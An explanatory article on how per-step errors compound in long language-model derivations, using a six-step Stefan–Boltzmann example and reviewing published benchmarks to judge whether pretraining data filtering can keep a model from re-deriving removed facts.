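# Error compounding in long scientific derivations by language models

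## Why errors multiply, and why it matters for missing knowledge

Error compounding means that a result becomes less likely to be correct as the chain of dependent inferences behind it grows longer. A student who gets each line of a calculation right 99 times in 100 will still get most hundred-line calculations wrong if nobody checks the lines. The same arithmetic applies when a language model reasons its way to a conclusion, and this matters for AI safety. Some developers remove text on a chosen subject from a model's training data, hoping that the model will then lack the knowledge. The model may still work out a missing fact from other things it learned. Error compounding is a reason to expect such attempts to fail, but how strong a reason depends on the length of the chain, how often the model makes mistakes, and whether it catches them.

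### How a model writes, and what filtering removes

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Models generate one token at a time because a computer can list probabilities for every word in a dictionary, but not for every possible sequence of the next hundred words (Dawid and LeCun, 2023, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*).

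Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each token from the text before it. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that because the network applies the same function every time and has no separate memory between tokens, whatever the model has worked out so far must be recoverable from the text. Once written, a wrong statement becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

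Most of what a model learns comes from pretraining, in which developers adjust the network until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next in an enormous body of mostly human text. Developers then train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of matching a text, and the models come to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. This reasoning works as scratch paper and makes a large difference on long chains of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps of a simple task in which each step builds on the last when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100.

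In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes documents on some subject from the training text before training the model, typically finding them with keyword lists or an automatic classifier. A model trained on the remaining text is a filtered model. If the filter missed nothing, the filtered model never stored the removed facts, whereas a model taught after training to refuse certain questions may still hold them in its network.

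However, a filter removes documents, and a fact can still follow from the documents that remain. Suppose a developer removes every text that gives the escape velocity of Mars, the speed a projectile needs to leave the planet for good. The data still contain the planet's mass and radius, Newton's law of gravitation and the conservation of energy. From these, a model can write down the energy that binds a body to the surface, set it equal to the body's kinetic energy, solve for the speed and put in the numbers. A derivation like this is a chain of inferences from known premises to a result the model was not given. A premise is a fact or rule that the derivation takes as given, and a step is one inference whose result later inferences use. By this count, the escape velocity of Mars is four steps from its premises, which is clearly within a model's reach.

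Other facts take many more steps to derive. Anyone who relies on a filter therefore needs to know how long a derivation must be before the model almost never completes it, if the filter removed a fact but left its premises. Here we assume that the filter is perfect and that the model has no search engine and no user who pastes the missing fact into the conversation.

### The simplest answer

Let p be the per-step success rate, the probability that a step is correct given that the steps before it were correct. If p is the same at every step and the model never repairs a mistake, a derivation of n steps succeeds with probability

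p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

To find the length at which success falls to a chosen level s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), and so

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. The usual measure is the length at s = 50%, which Sinha and colleagues call the horizon length. The table gives the horizon length for three per-step success rates, along with the lengths at which overall success falls to one in a hundred and one in a million, all rounded to the nearest step.

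| Per-step success rate p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 1% success | Steps at one-in-a-million success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 | 131 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 | 1,375 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 | 13,809 |

Like a radioactive substance over each half-life, a model's chance of getting a derivation right halves with each additional horizon length. It falls to about one in a thousand after ten horizon lengths and about one in a million after twenty. The derivations that a model almost never gets right are therefore much longer than the lengths in the 50% column. A model still correctly derives a fact just beyond its horizon on nearly half its attempts.

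When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is very nearly −e, so the 50% length is about 0.69/e. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length. For example, raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 increases it from 69 steps to 138. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 slightly more than doubles it, from 6.6 steps to 13.5.

A model completes a 30-step derivation about 4% of the time at p = 0.9, about 74% at p = 0.99, and about 97% at p = 0.999. The missing fact and the filter are the same in all three cases. We can therefore infer very little about a fact's safety from its being "30 steps away" unless we also know the error rate.

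### Where the argument comes from

The formula is elementary, and engineers have long used similar ones for machines with many parts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University, made it famous in the debate over large language models (LLMs). On 24 March 2023 he spoke at a public debate at New York University, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). Sinha and colleagues cite his slides, which include one headed "Auto-regressive LLMs are Doomed". A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves a thread in which LeCun made the same argument and linked to the slides.

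The slide also appears in LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. It shows a tree of all possible token sequences, with a much smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the correct tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun adds that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In the thread, he grants that training can make e smaller, but he argues that removing the decay would require a model that is equally fluent but not autoregressive.

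Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, credits the most-cited statement of the argument to LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. That attribution looks doubtful. Dawid and LeCun's notes, based on LeCun's July 2022 lectures, present the ideas of that paper, but their section on the limits of machine learning contains no formula for accumulating errors. It makes a related complaint, that most systems perform a constant number of computations between input and output and cannot reason or plan. LeCun's own thread and the citation in Sinha and colleagues both point to the 2023 debate, so the March 2023 slide is safer to cite.

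LeCun repeated his conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. His argument for it assumes that errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he conceded this was a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

### Three assumptions

According to Miranda, the formula holds only if the error rate is constant along the sequence, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. He writes that "the algebra is fine", and the dispute is over whether real systems meet these conditions.

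There is a prior problem of units. LeCun counts tokens, and most tokens in a derivation carry no inference at all. At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct text would halve about every 70 tokens, or every few sentences, and current models plainly write correct text much longer than that. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build their objection on this. They separate a small set of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, from the rest, which grammar and context all but dictate. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct text becomes roughly

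(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much smaller rate on the others. The change matters. For 1,000 tokens with a uniform 1% error rate, the old formula gives one chance in 23,000. If only 9% of the tokens are key, which is the share Arbuzov and colleagues take from an earlier measurement, and the others never fail, the figure is 40%.

They also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, or even stops growing, in which case reliability would level off as the text got longer. By their own account, this is a synthesis of other people's findings, and nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. This suggestion is also the least useful part of their argument for derivations. An essay may depend on only a few decisions, but every step in a derivation is a decision by definition, so a longer derivation has more of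 them. It still makes sense to count steps instead of tokens. This makes the exponent much smaller, although it still grows with the length of the derivation.

Whether pⁿ assumes *independence* depends on how the error rate is measured. However errors are related, the chance that all steps are correct equals the chance that step one is correct, times the chance that step two is correct given that step one is, and so on down the chain. If p is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps were, pⁿ requires only that p stay the same throughout. Sinha and colleagues instead define step accuracy as the share of correct steps, whether or not the earlier steps were correct. If one mistake tends to lead to others, that average is lower than p, and raising it to the nth power underestimates the model's ability, which is the dangerous direction of error when judging a filter.

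A constant error rate is the easiest assumption to test because it predicts that accuracy falls exponentially with length. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with one right answer and found that accuracy dropped faster than any single exponential once the output passed a certain length, typically between 10 and 300 items. Outputs of that length are far shorter than the models' context windows, so running out of context cannot be the main cause. The study suggests that errors at different positions are coupled, an explanation that fits the data but is not derived from how the networks work. Whatever the cause, a p measured on short chains would overestimate a language model's accuracy on long ones. Sinha and colleagues also find that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on.

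*No recovery* is the most criticised part of the argument. The case for it starts from exposure bias, the mismatch between pretraining, where the model learns from text that people wrote, and generation, where it reads text that it wrote itself. *Contra LeCun* quotes a defender of LeCun who gives an example from chess. A model analysing a game writes that the queen was captured when it was not. Chess books do not contain that sort of mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover from it, treats the capture as real and drifts into nonsense. The defender argues that fixing this by imitation alone would require a vast collection of model mistakes with their corrections.

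According to Arbuzov and colleagues, the writer Gwern replied in the same discussion that models already recover from errors. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong intermediate answer and then correct it, so the probability of error can rise and then fall. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it does not show that recovery is common or that models recover from the kind of error that matters in a long derivation. The defender's argument was also about systems that learn purely by imitation. Reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning, which exposes them to their own output and rewards correct results.

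One could keep the formula by defining e as the rate of mistakes that the model never repairs. But e would then differ from the rate of all mistakes seen in a transcript, and measuring it would require following each mistake to find out whether the model repairs it.

Theorists disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that a model cannot recover from errors. It scores an output by its distance from a reference text and requires that later tokens never reduce that distance. This is reasonable if every token counts, but too strict for a derivation, where an error on line 5 that the model corrects on line 9 does not affect the result. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats the claim of a fundamental limit as speculation. It cites a proof that next-token training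 can avoid error amplification entirely if the model can represent the true pattern of the text. That condition is hard to meet for human language, and the paper also examines what happens when it fails.

### The same formula, read the other way

The defender of LeCun in *Contra LeCun* says that halving the error rate, "a truly outstanding feat", only doubles the length of a model's coherent output. Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra but consider the doubling impressive.

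They focus on the region near p = 1, where small gains in p greatly lengthen the horizon. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, a gain of nine percentage points, lengthens the horizon tenfold. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon tenfold again, although a gain of less than one point would look like stagnation on a chart of test scores. They also calculate the p needed for the horizon to keep doubling. A horizon of one step needs p = 50%, and horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps need 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. Each doubling requires a smaller improvement than the one before, so the length of task a model can complete can grow at a steady exponential rate even as gains on short tests shrink. The formula doesn't show how hard those last small gains are to achieve.

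Sinha and colleagues connect this to measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of the software tasks AI systems can finish. In METR's early figures, that length doubled every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR measures length in hours of skilled human work, so its figures do not translate directly into numbers of steps, but they suggest that the length of real tasks these systems can finish has grown quickly.

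If errors multiply, a small improvement in per-step accuracy, p, can let a model derive knowledge that was removed from its training data. Consider a fact 100 steps from its premises. At p = 0.95, a model derives it about 6 times in 1,000, and a developer might reasonably feel safe. At 0.99 the figure is 37%, and at 0.999 it is 90%. A filter that works for one generation of models can therefore fail for the next even if the data is unchanged, and the improvement responsible may be too small to notice on an ordinary test. Per-step accuracy is also hard to measure. A tester who checks 100 steps and finds no mistake has still not ruled out p = 0.97, which would put the horizon at only 23 steps, and the true horizon could as easily be in the hundreds.

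Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and drop its assumptions in their own experiments. They also separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and their experiments give the model the plan. A model trying to derive a missing fact has to choose the right inference as well as perform it, so a p measured on tasks that come with instructions will be too high.

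### From the formula to an estimate

The formula gives a starting figure, and the rest of the work consists in correcting it, in roughly this order.

1. Count the steps. What matters is the shortest derivation of the fact from premises the filter left in place, since a longer route proves nothing if a short one exists.
2. Measure p, on steps of the relevant kind and at the relevant length, with the choice of each step left to the model.
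3. Allow for repair. A model that catches half its mistakes in time has, in effect, half the error rate and so about twice the horizon.
4. Allow for repeated attempts and for checks. A 1% chance per attempt is not small for someone who can make a thousand attempts, provided that they can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.
5. Compare the result with real cases: how models do on actual scientific derivations, and what models trained without certain facts have managed to work out.
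6. Combine these into a judgement on whether the fact is effectively unreachable, meaning so unlikely to be derived correctly, or to be recognised as correct, that a stated budget of attempts will not yield it.

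## Counting the steps between what a model knows and a missing fact

Using the formula pⁿ requires knowing n, the number of steps in the derivation. The steps in deriving the escape velocity of Mars were easy to count because they form a single line. In most derivations, separate lines of reasoning meet, and two careful people can count the steps differently. The derivation of one law from nineteenth-century physics is short enough to count every step, and the law also contains a number that cannot be derived from the same premises.

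### The radiation law in six steps

The inside of a hot oven is full of heat radiation. Let u be the energy of that radiation per unit of volume and T the temperature of the walls. Josef Stefan concluded from measurements in 1879 that heat radiation grows with the fourth power of the temperature, and Ludwig Boltzmann derived the law from theory in 1884. Suppose a filter removes every text that states or derives this law but leaves the ordinary textbook physics around it. The model still has these premises:

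- The energy relation dU = T dS − p dV, which combines the first and second laws of thermodynamics. U is the total energy, S the entropy, p the pressure and V the volume.
- The Maxwell relation ∂S/∂V = ∂p/∂T, a standard identity that connects entropy with pressure.
- U = uV, where u depends on the temperature alone.
- p = u/3, the pressure that the radiation exerts on the walls.

In the table, derivatives with respect to V hold T fixed, and vice versa. The letter p stands for pressure here and in the table, and for the per-step success rate everywhere else.

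| Step | Result | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∂U/∂V = T ∂S/∂V − p | energy relation |
| 2 | ∂U/∂V = T ∂p/∂T − p | step 1, Maxwell relation |
| 3 | ∂U/∂V = u | U = uV |
| 4 | ∂p/∂T = (1/3) du/dT | p = u/3 |
| 5 | 4u = T du/dT | steps 2, 3 and 4, p = u/3 |
| 6 | u = aT⁴ | step 5 |

Step 5 combines the earlier results into u = (T/3) du/dT − u/3, multiplies by three and collects the terms in u. Step 6 rewrites this as du/u = 4 dT/T and integrates to get u = aT⁴, where a is an unknown constant. Doubling an oven's temperature therefore multiplies its radiant energy by 16.

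### What to count

A derivation can be drawn as a set of points, one for each result, with arrows from each result to the results it uses. The premises are the points with no outgoing arrows. No result may depend on itself, even indirectly, so the arrows never form a loop. The drawing is therefore a directed acyclic graph.

The longest path through this graph has four inferences, running from step 6 back through steps 5, 2 and 1. Steps 3 and 4 are on shorter branches, but the law depends on all six steps, so the exponent in pⁿ is six. If the model drops the factor of 1/3 in step 4, for example, it gets an energy that grows as T to the power 4/3, even if it gets every step on the longest path right. At a per-step success rate of 0.9, the model gets the law right 53% of the time, whereas counting only the longest path would give 66%.

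The longest path instead measures how long the work would take a large team. People could do steps 1, 3 and 4 at the same time, and the whole derivation would need only four rounds. Adding people saves time but doesn't reduce the number of inferences that have to be right.

The total number of inferences in a derivation can be much larger than its depth. *The Derivation Penalty in Premise-Erasure Caching* (Xu, 2026) compares two artificial reasoning systems. In a chain, each step adds one new premise to the result so far. In a balanced merge, each level joins two results from the level below. If both start by combining two premises, a chain seven levels deep contains 7 inferences and a merge seven levels deep contains 127. If each inference succeeds 99% of the time, the chain is correct 93% of the time and the merge 28%.

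Xu studies missing premises rather than mistaken steps. Each premise disappears with probability ε, independently of the others, so a result that needs κ different premises survives with probability (1 − ε)^κ. When ε is 0.2%, a chain can meet a set reliability target with up to 177 levels, while a merge can meet it with only up to 7. These figures do not measure reasoning errors, so ε is not one minus the per-step success rate p. But a language model can also misremember a premise, which pⁿ does not account for. If it recalls each of κ premises correctly with probability r, and recall errors are independent of reasoning errors, it succeeds with probability r^κ × pⁿ. In a merge, κ is about as large as n, so poor recall can lower the chance of success as much as poor reasoning.

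A model's transcript usually contains steps that aren't in the graph. Dead ends and side calculations don't count towards n, because a mistake in them doesn't change the answer. A result that the model uses in several places counts once.

### Depth relative to a set of premises

The derivation depth of a fact is the smallest number of inferences needed to derive it from a stated set of premises. Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026) formally define this in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, writing N(q | B) for the depth of a result q given a set of premises B. This depth is the n in the formula.

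Confusingly, they use "derivation depth" only for the longest path. In their definition, a premise has depth 0, any other result is one deeper than the deepest result it directly uses, and a result that doesn't follow from B has infinite depth. They also fix one standard inference for each result, so their depth is measured along a single route, whereas N is measured along the shortest of all routes. Below, depth means N unless stated otherwise.

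Depth depends on B, so the same fact can be more steps away for one reader than for another. Qiu and colleagues separate a core of facts, none of which follows from the rest, from the stored shortcuts that do follow. The Maxwell relation is a shortcut because thermodynamics already implies it. Adding shortcuts to the premises can only shorten derivations. Textbooks consist largely of shortcuts, so a model trained on them starts from all of those shortcuts rather than from the axioms. Counting from first principles would overstate the number of steps and make a fact look much safer than it is.

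The paper's main theorem relates a result's depth to the amount of information needed to describe it. Writing down a derivation requires naming the rule for each step and pointing to the earlier results it uses. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits, and in general a derivation of n steps from m premises takes roughly n × log₂(m + n) bits, times a constant. Anyone who has the premises can replay this record and recover the result, so a result with no short description cannot be just a few steps away. The reverse, that a result many steps away has no short description, holds only for typical results, and only where a vast number of different results lie at each distance, so that most of them have no description shorter than their derivation.

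The theorem does not support judging a fact's depth by how complicated it looks. Qiu and colleagues give a counterexample, a theory with exactly one result at each level. The thousandth result is a thousand steps away, yet "number 1,000" identifies it in about ten bits plus a fixed overhead. Scientific laws are often like this. People value them because they express a lot in few symbols, which makes them unlike typical results.

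The theorem also assumes that the longest path and N stay within a constant factor of each other, which Qiu and colleagues say tree-like proofs may violate. Xu assumes that the two are equal in both the chain and the merge, which seems to conflict with Xu's own count of 127 inferences in a merge of seven levels. The survival formula does not depend on that assumption. Qiu and colleagues also require a procedure that can always decide whether one fact follows from others, and no such procedure exists for first-order logic in general. They say they are not proposing a universal measure of proofs. Their only experiments use artificial graphs and no language model, and every inference in their theory is valid. These papers give someone judging a filter a precise way to define n, but no evidence about how often a real model would get n steps right.

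### Removing a premise and finding another route

Suppose the filter also removes the Maxwell relation. The model can rebuild it by defining a new quantity, F = U − TS, and working out that dF = −S dT − p dV. The Maxwell relation then follows because the mixed second derivatives of F are the same in either order. This lengthens the derivation of the radiation law from six steps to eight. At a per-step success rate of 0.9, the chance of success falls from 53% to 43%. At 0.99, it falls only from 94% to 92%, which is probably too little to justify the filtering.

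Qiu and colleagues prove that removing premises lengthens the longest path by at most the depth of the deepest lost premise, measured from the premises that remain. Here the limit is two, and the actual increase is one, from four to five. The number of inferences grows by at most the total needed to rebuild each lost premise that the derivation uses, so the increases from removing many shortcuts can add up. If the model cannot rebuild one of the lost premises, the limit is infinite and the model cannot complete the derivation by this route.

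Closing one route may achieve nothing if there is another. The radiation law also follows without the Maxwell relation:

1. Since U = uV, dU = V (du/dT) dT + u dV.
2. Put this and p = u/3 into the energy relation and solve for the change in entropy, which gives dS = (V/T)(du/dT) dT + (4u/3T) dV.
3. The order of differentiation makes no difference for S either, so (1/T) du/dT must equal the derivative of 4u/3T with respect to T. This simplifies to 4u = T du/dT.
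4. Integrate to get u = aT⁴.

This takes four steps, or five if the simplification in step 3 counts separately, so the law's depth was never six. A developer who found the six-step derivation, removed the Maxwell relation and recorded a new depth of eight would have overestimated the depth by a factor of two. Measuring the longest path would not have revealed the difference between the original routes, because its length is four in both.

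Finding a derivation shows that the depth is *at most* that derivation's length. Showing that the depth is at least that much would require ruling out every shorter route, and Qiu and colleagues note that even listing all the shortest derivations may be infeasible. The risk is one-sided for anyone relying on a filter, because an overlooked shortcut always makes the fact easier to reach than estimated. It is sensible to have several experts look for routes separately and to use the shortest one, though a model may still find a shorter route that they all missed.

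Documents that the filter misses can do more harm than removing premises does good. Qiu and colleagues point out that an added premise can shorten a derivation by any amount, since it may be the result itself. It may also be an intermediate result. In their artificial graphs, the share of derivable results fell sharply as they deleted premises, but storing some intermediate results kept more results derivable at every level of deletion. Xu's survival formula assumes that each result has exactly one derivation. Important scientific results usually have several, so the formula would overstate a filter's effectiveness in science.

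### Choosing the unit

So far, each line in a table has counted as one step, but someone else could reasonably divide the derivations differently. Step 6 of the radiation law could be three steps (separate the variables, integrate, take exponentials), and an expert might do steps 1 to 5 as one step. The formal systems of Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem because, unlike ordinary scientific writing, they have a fixed, finite list of rules, and each use of a rule is one step.

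The choice of step size does not affect the answer as long as it is consistent. If we merge every k steps into one larger step, the number of steps falls from n to n/k, and each larger step succeeds with probability pᵏ. The overall chance of success is then (pᵏ)^(n/k) = pⁿ, the same as before.

If n (the number of steps) and p (the success rate per step) use different units, the estimate will be wrong, and the arithmetic won't reveal the error. For example, suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on one token in 10,000, and a derivation has 600 tokens and six intermediate results. The model's success rate is 0.9999 per token and about 0.99 per intermediate result, and either rate gives an overall chance of 94% when used with the matching count. Combining the token rate with the six results gives 99.9%, while combining the rate per result with the 600 tokens gives 0.2%.

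Tokens are a poor unit for other reasons too. Their number depends on the model's vocabulary and wordiness, and it is often unclear whether a single token is "wrong" when many continuations would have been fine. Sentences have similar problems, since one may contain three inferences and the next none. Intermediate results work best, because a grader can mark each as right or wrong given the ones before it, and because two models that write very differently can still reach the same results. Grading intermediate results also avoids penalising a model for a slip it corrects before stating the result. Whoever estimates p should then use the same grader and results of about the same size.

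Steps also differ in difficulty, and an average hides this. Suppose a model gets five of six steps right 99.9% of the time and the remaining one 60% of the time. The chance of getting all six right is the product of the six rates, just under 60%. Averaging the rates first gives 93%, and raising that to the sixth power gives 66%. One hard step can lower the chance of success more than dozens of easy ones, so the number of steps is very little help in predicting success here unless we also know which step is hard.

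### Do mistakes concentrate in a few tokens?

Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 5% to 10% of tokens are key tokens. Neither of the measurements behind this estimate counts mistakes, so the evidence does not show that the mistakes that matter happen only at key tokens. If they did, a tester could ignore most of what a model writes.

The 9% figure comes from Fang and colleagues (2024), who compared how well a model predicts each token with a long stretch of earlier text and with a short one. About 9% of tokens in natural text became much easier to predict with the long stretch. Prediction error on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with performance on long-text tasks, while error on the other 91% showed essentially no correlation. This is good evidence that a model's ability to use distant context can be measured on a minority of tokens. But how far back a token's context lies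 doesn't determine how hard the token is to predict. A model may easily produce the name of a character from chapter one and still get a multiplication wrong when it depends only on the previous line.

The range of 5% to 10% comes from work on adversarial attacks, in which changing that share of carefully chosen input tokens was enough to flip a model's decision. This measures how sensitive the model is to tampering, not where it goes wrong when it writes its own text. Arbuzov and colleagues take the agreement between the two percentages as a sign of something basic in the structure of language, but the two methods measure different things, so the agreement may equally be a coincidence.

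They also describe the share of key tokens as stable, which does not fit their suggestion that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If 9% of tokens are key however long the text is, a text ten times as long has ten times as many key tokens, and the chance of a correct result still falls exponentially, only at a slower rate. They cite a method that compresses a model's context by 99% with little loss of accuracy. They argue that this would be impossible unless the number of key tokens had a ceiling, but 1% of a longer text is still more tokens.

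To find out whether mistakes cluster on a few steps of a derivation, someone would have to mark where the first mistake occurs in each of many derivations.

### Facts that no derivation reaches

The radiation law u = aT⁴ does not determine the value of a. The premises behind it (the energy relation, the Maxwell relation, U = uV and p = u/3) would all still hold if a were twice as large, or had any other value, so no valid argument from them can determine a either. The depth of that value is therefore infinite, even for a perfect reasoner.

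This suggests testing any missing fact by trying to change it while keeping every premise true. If that is possible, the fact does not follow from the premises, however long the derivation. If nobody can find a way to do it, the fact may or may not follow. Listing the premises is the hard part, since a model can draw on everything in its training data.

With more premises, a comes within reach. Add Boltzmann's constant k, the speed of light c and Planck's constant h, together with the idea that light of a given frequency comes in packets of energy. A model can then count the possible waves in the oven, find the average energy of each, and add up over all frequencies. The result is

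a = 8π⁵k⁴ / (15c³h³) ≈ 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per cubic metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

However, Max Planck obtained the value of h by fitting his formula to measurements of heat radiation rather than by reasoning, so every value of a ultimately depends on an experiment.

The amount of reasoning needed to derive the radiation constant *a* also depends on how precise the answer must be. The only combination of k, c and h with the right units is k⁴/(hc)³ times a pure number, and a model can work that out in a line or two. The pure number is about 163. If the model uses h/2π in place of h, as physicists often do, the number is about 0.66, and guessing 1 gives a value about 50% too high. A rough answer can take far fewer steps than an exact one, so anyone counting steps should first state the required accuracy.

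Many facts fall between these cases because they can be derived from known laws in principle but not in practice. The boiling point of water follows from the quantum mechanics of hydrogen and oxygen, but the calculation takes far more arithmetic than anyone could write out. A model that can't run the calculation on a computer effectively has to look up the boiling point or measure it. Much of chemistry and biology is like this, which is a point in favour of filtering, because a filter is more likely to keep a model from a measured quantity than from a theoretical relationship.

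But the filter has to remove every measurement that determines the quantity, including those in unexpected places. Astronomy books give the temperature of the Sun's surface as about 5,772 kelvin and its output as about 63 million watts per square metre. Physics books give the emission from a hot surface of this kind as uc/4 per unit of area. Setting uc/4 equal to the Sun's output gives u, and dividing u by the fourth power of the temperature gives a = 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁶ again. The two agree because astronomers use the radiation law to calculate the temperature from the Sun's output, so the published temperature already depends on the value of a. A filter that removed both a and h but left the solar data would leave the missing number about two steps away.

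## Measuring how accuracy falls as a chain gets longer

Once we have counted the steps, we need p, the chance of getting each one right. Researchers have mostly measured it on arithmetic and puzzles, where a computer can generate problems of any length and grade every line. Their tests also show whether p stays the same as the chain grows, as it must for the formula pⁿ to hold.

### Early tests on multiplication and puzzles

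Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, ran the best-known early tests. They gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of problem: multiplying whole numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two that are next to each other. A fixed procedure solves each kind, so they could draw every solution as a graph of steps and choose the size of the graph.

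Dziri and colleagues found that accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. On three-digit by three-digit multiplication, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 59%. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, and training on worked solutions did not fix this. Correctly solved problems also shared more of their working with the training data than incorrectly solved ones did. The researchers concluded that the models were largely matching patterns instead of applying a general procedure.

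They graded the working as well as the answers. Some lines were wrong because the model made a mistake on that line, and others because they correctly used an earlier wrong result. The second kind was usually more common, as we would expect if one mistake makes everything after it wrong. But on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size outside the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Estimating p from final answers alone would therefore overestimate it here.

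Dziri and colleagues also proved two results about how errors grow. One concerns width, where a solver does n separate calculations and then combines them. Long multiplication by an n-digit number works this way, with one row for each digit. If each row is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, all n rows are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The final answer is right slightly more often, because wrong rows occasionally add up to the right total.

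The result about depth covers calculations that each start from the result of the last. Let sₙ be the chance that the result is right after n steps, and suppose that a wrong result turns back into the right one with probability at most c per step. Then

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) sₙ₋₁ + c (1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term is the chance of staying correct, and the second is the chance of recovering from an error by luck. As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε) instead of zero. With ε = 1% and c = 0.1%, it levels off at about 9%. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is tiny for tasks like theirs, which puts the limit close to zero. But a model that checks its own work could have a much larger c.

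The two proofs don't depend on how language models work, so they also apply to people who make mistakes at a fixed rate and seldom recover. They show what follows from a given error rate, but we still have to measure that rate.

### Reasoning models and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Reasoning models can handle longer problems than other models before their accuracy drops. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge et al., 2025) tested models on counting how often each word on a list occurs in a paragraph. With six words and a minimum paragraph size of 150, GPT-4o solved 30% of the problems in at least one of five attempts, while the reasoning model o1 solved 95%. But o1 fell below 40% when the minimum size rose to 2,000, even with only three words to count. The paper describes the longer problems as more tedious, not more difficult, and attributes many of the failures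 to small errors adding up.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple drew a stronger conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They reported that accuracy collapsed completely beyond a certain point, and took the collapse as a sign that the models' reasoning had failed. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that some answers may have exceeded the models' output limits. One of these critiques began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its points legitimate.

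Sinha and colleagues argue instead that the models evidently know the plan but fail to carry it out, because they make many correct moves before they go wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, tested a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt contains a simple rule for choosing the disk at every move. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

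Slips in execution alone can cause accuracy to collapse, though other things may also have gone wrong in Apple's tests. Reducing slips will not help a model that lacks a necessary fact or cannot find the right line of argument.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

In a task designed by Sinha and colleagues, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't have to plan or recall any facts, so almost any failure is a slip in carrying out these steps.

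They ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. If p were constant, it could be at most about 95.5%, which is clearly lower than the model's accuracy on the first turn. Larger models also stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones that had started equally well.

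Accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on. The two plausible reasons were that the text was getting longer and that it contained more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that errors in a model's earlier answers increase its chance of making new ones.

To separate the effect of text length from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, and only the length of the text could explain the drop. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, although the text was just as long. The largest models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 if the history was correct, but their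 accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Greater size therefore reduced the effect of length but did not eliminate self-conditioning.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The setup also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn from scratch. The second explanation would not apply to a long derivation in a single response, where the earlier reasoning stays in view and later steps have to use it.

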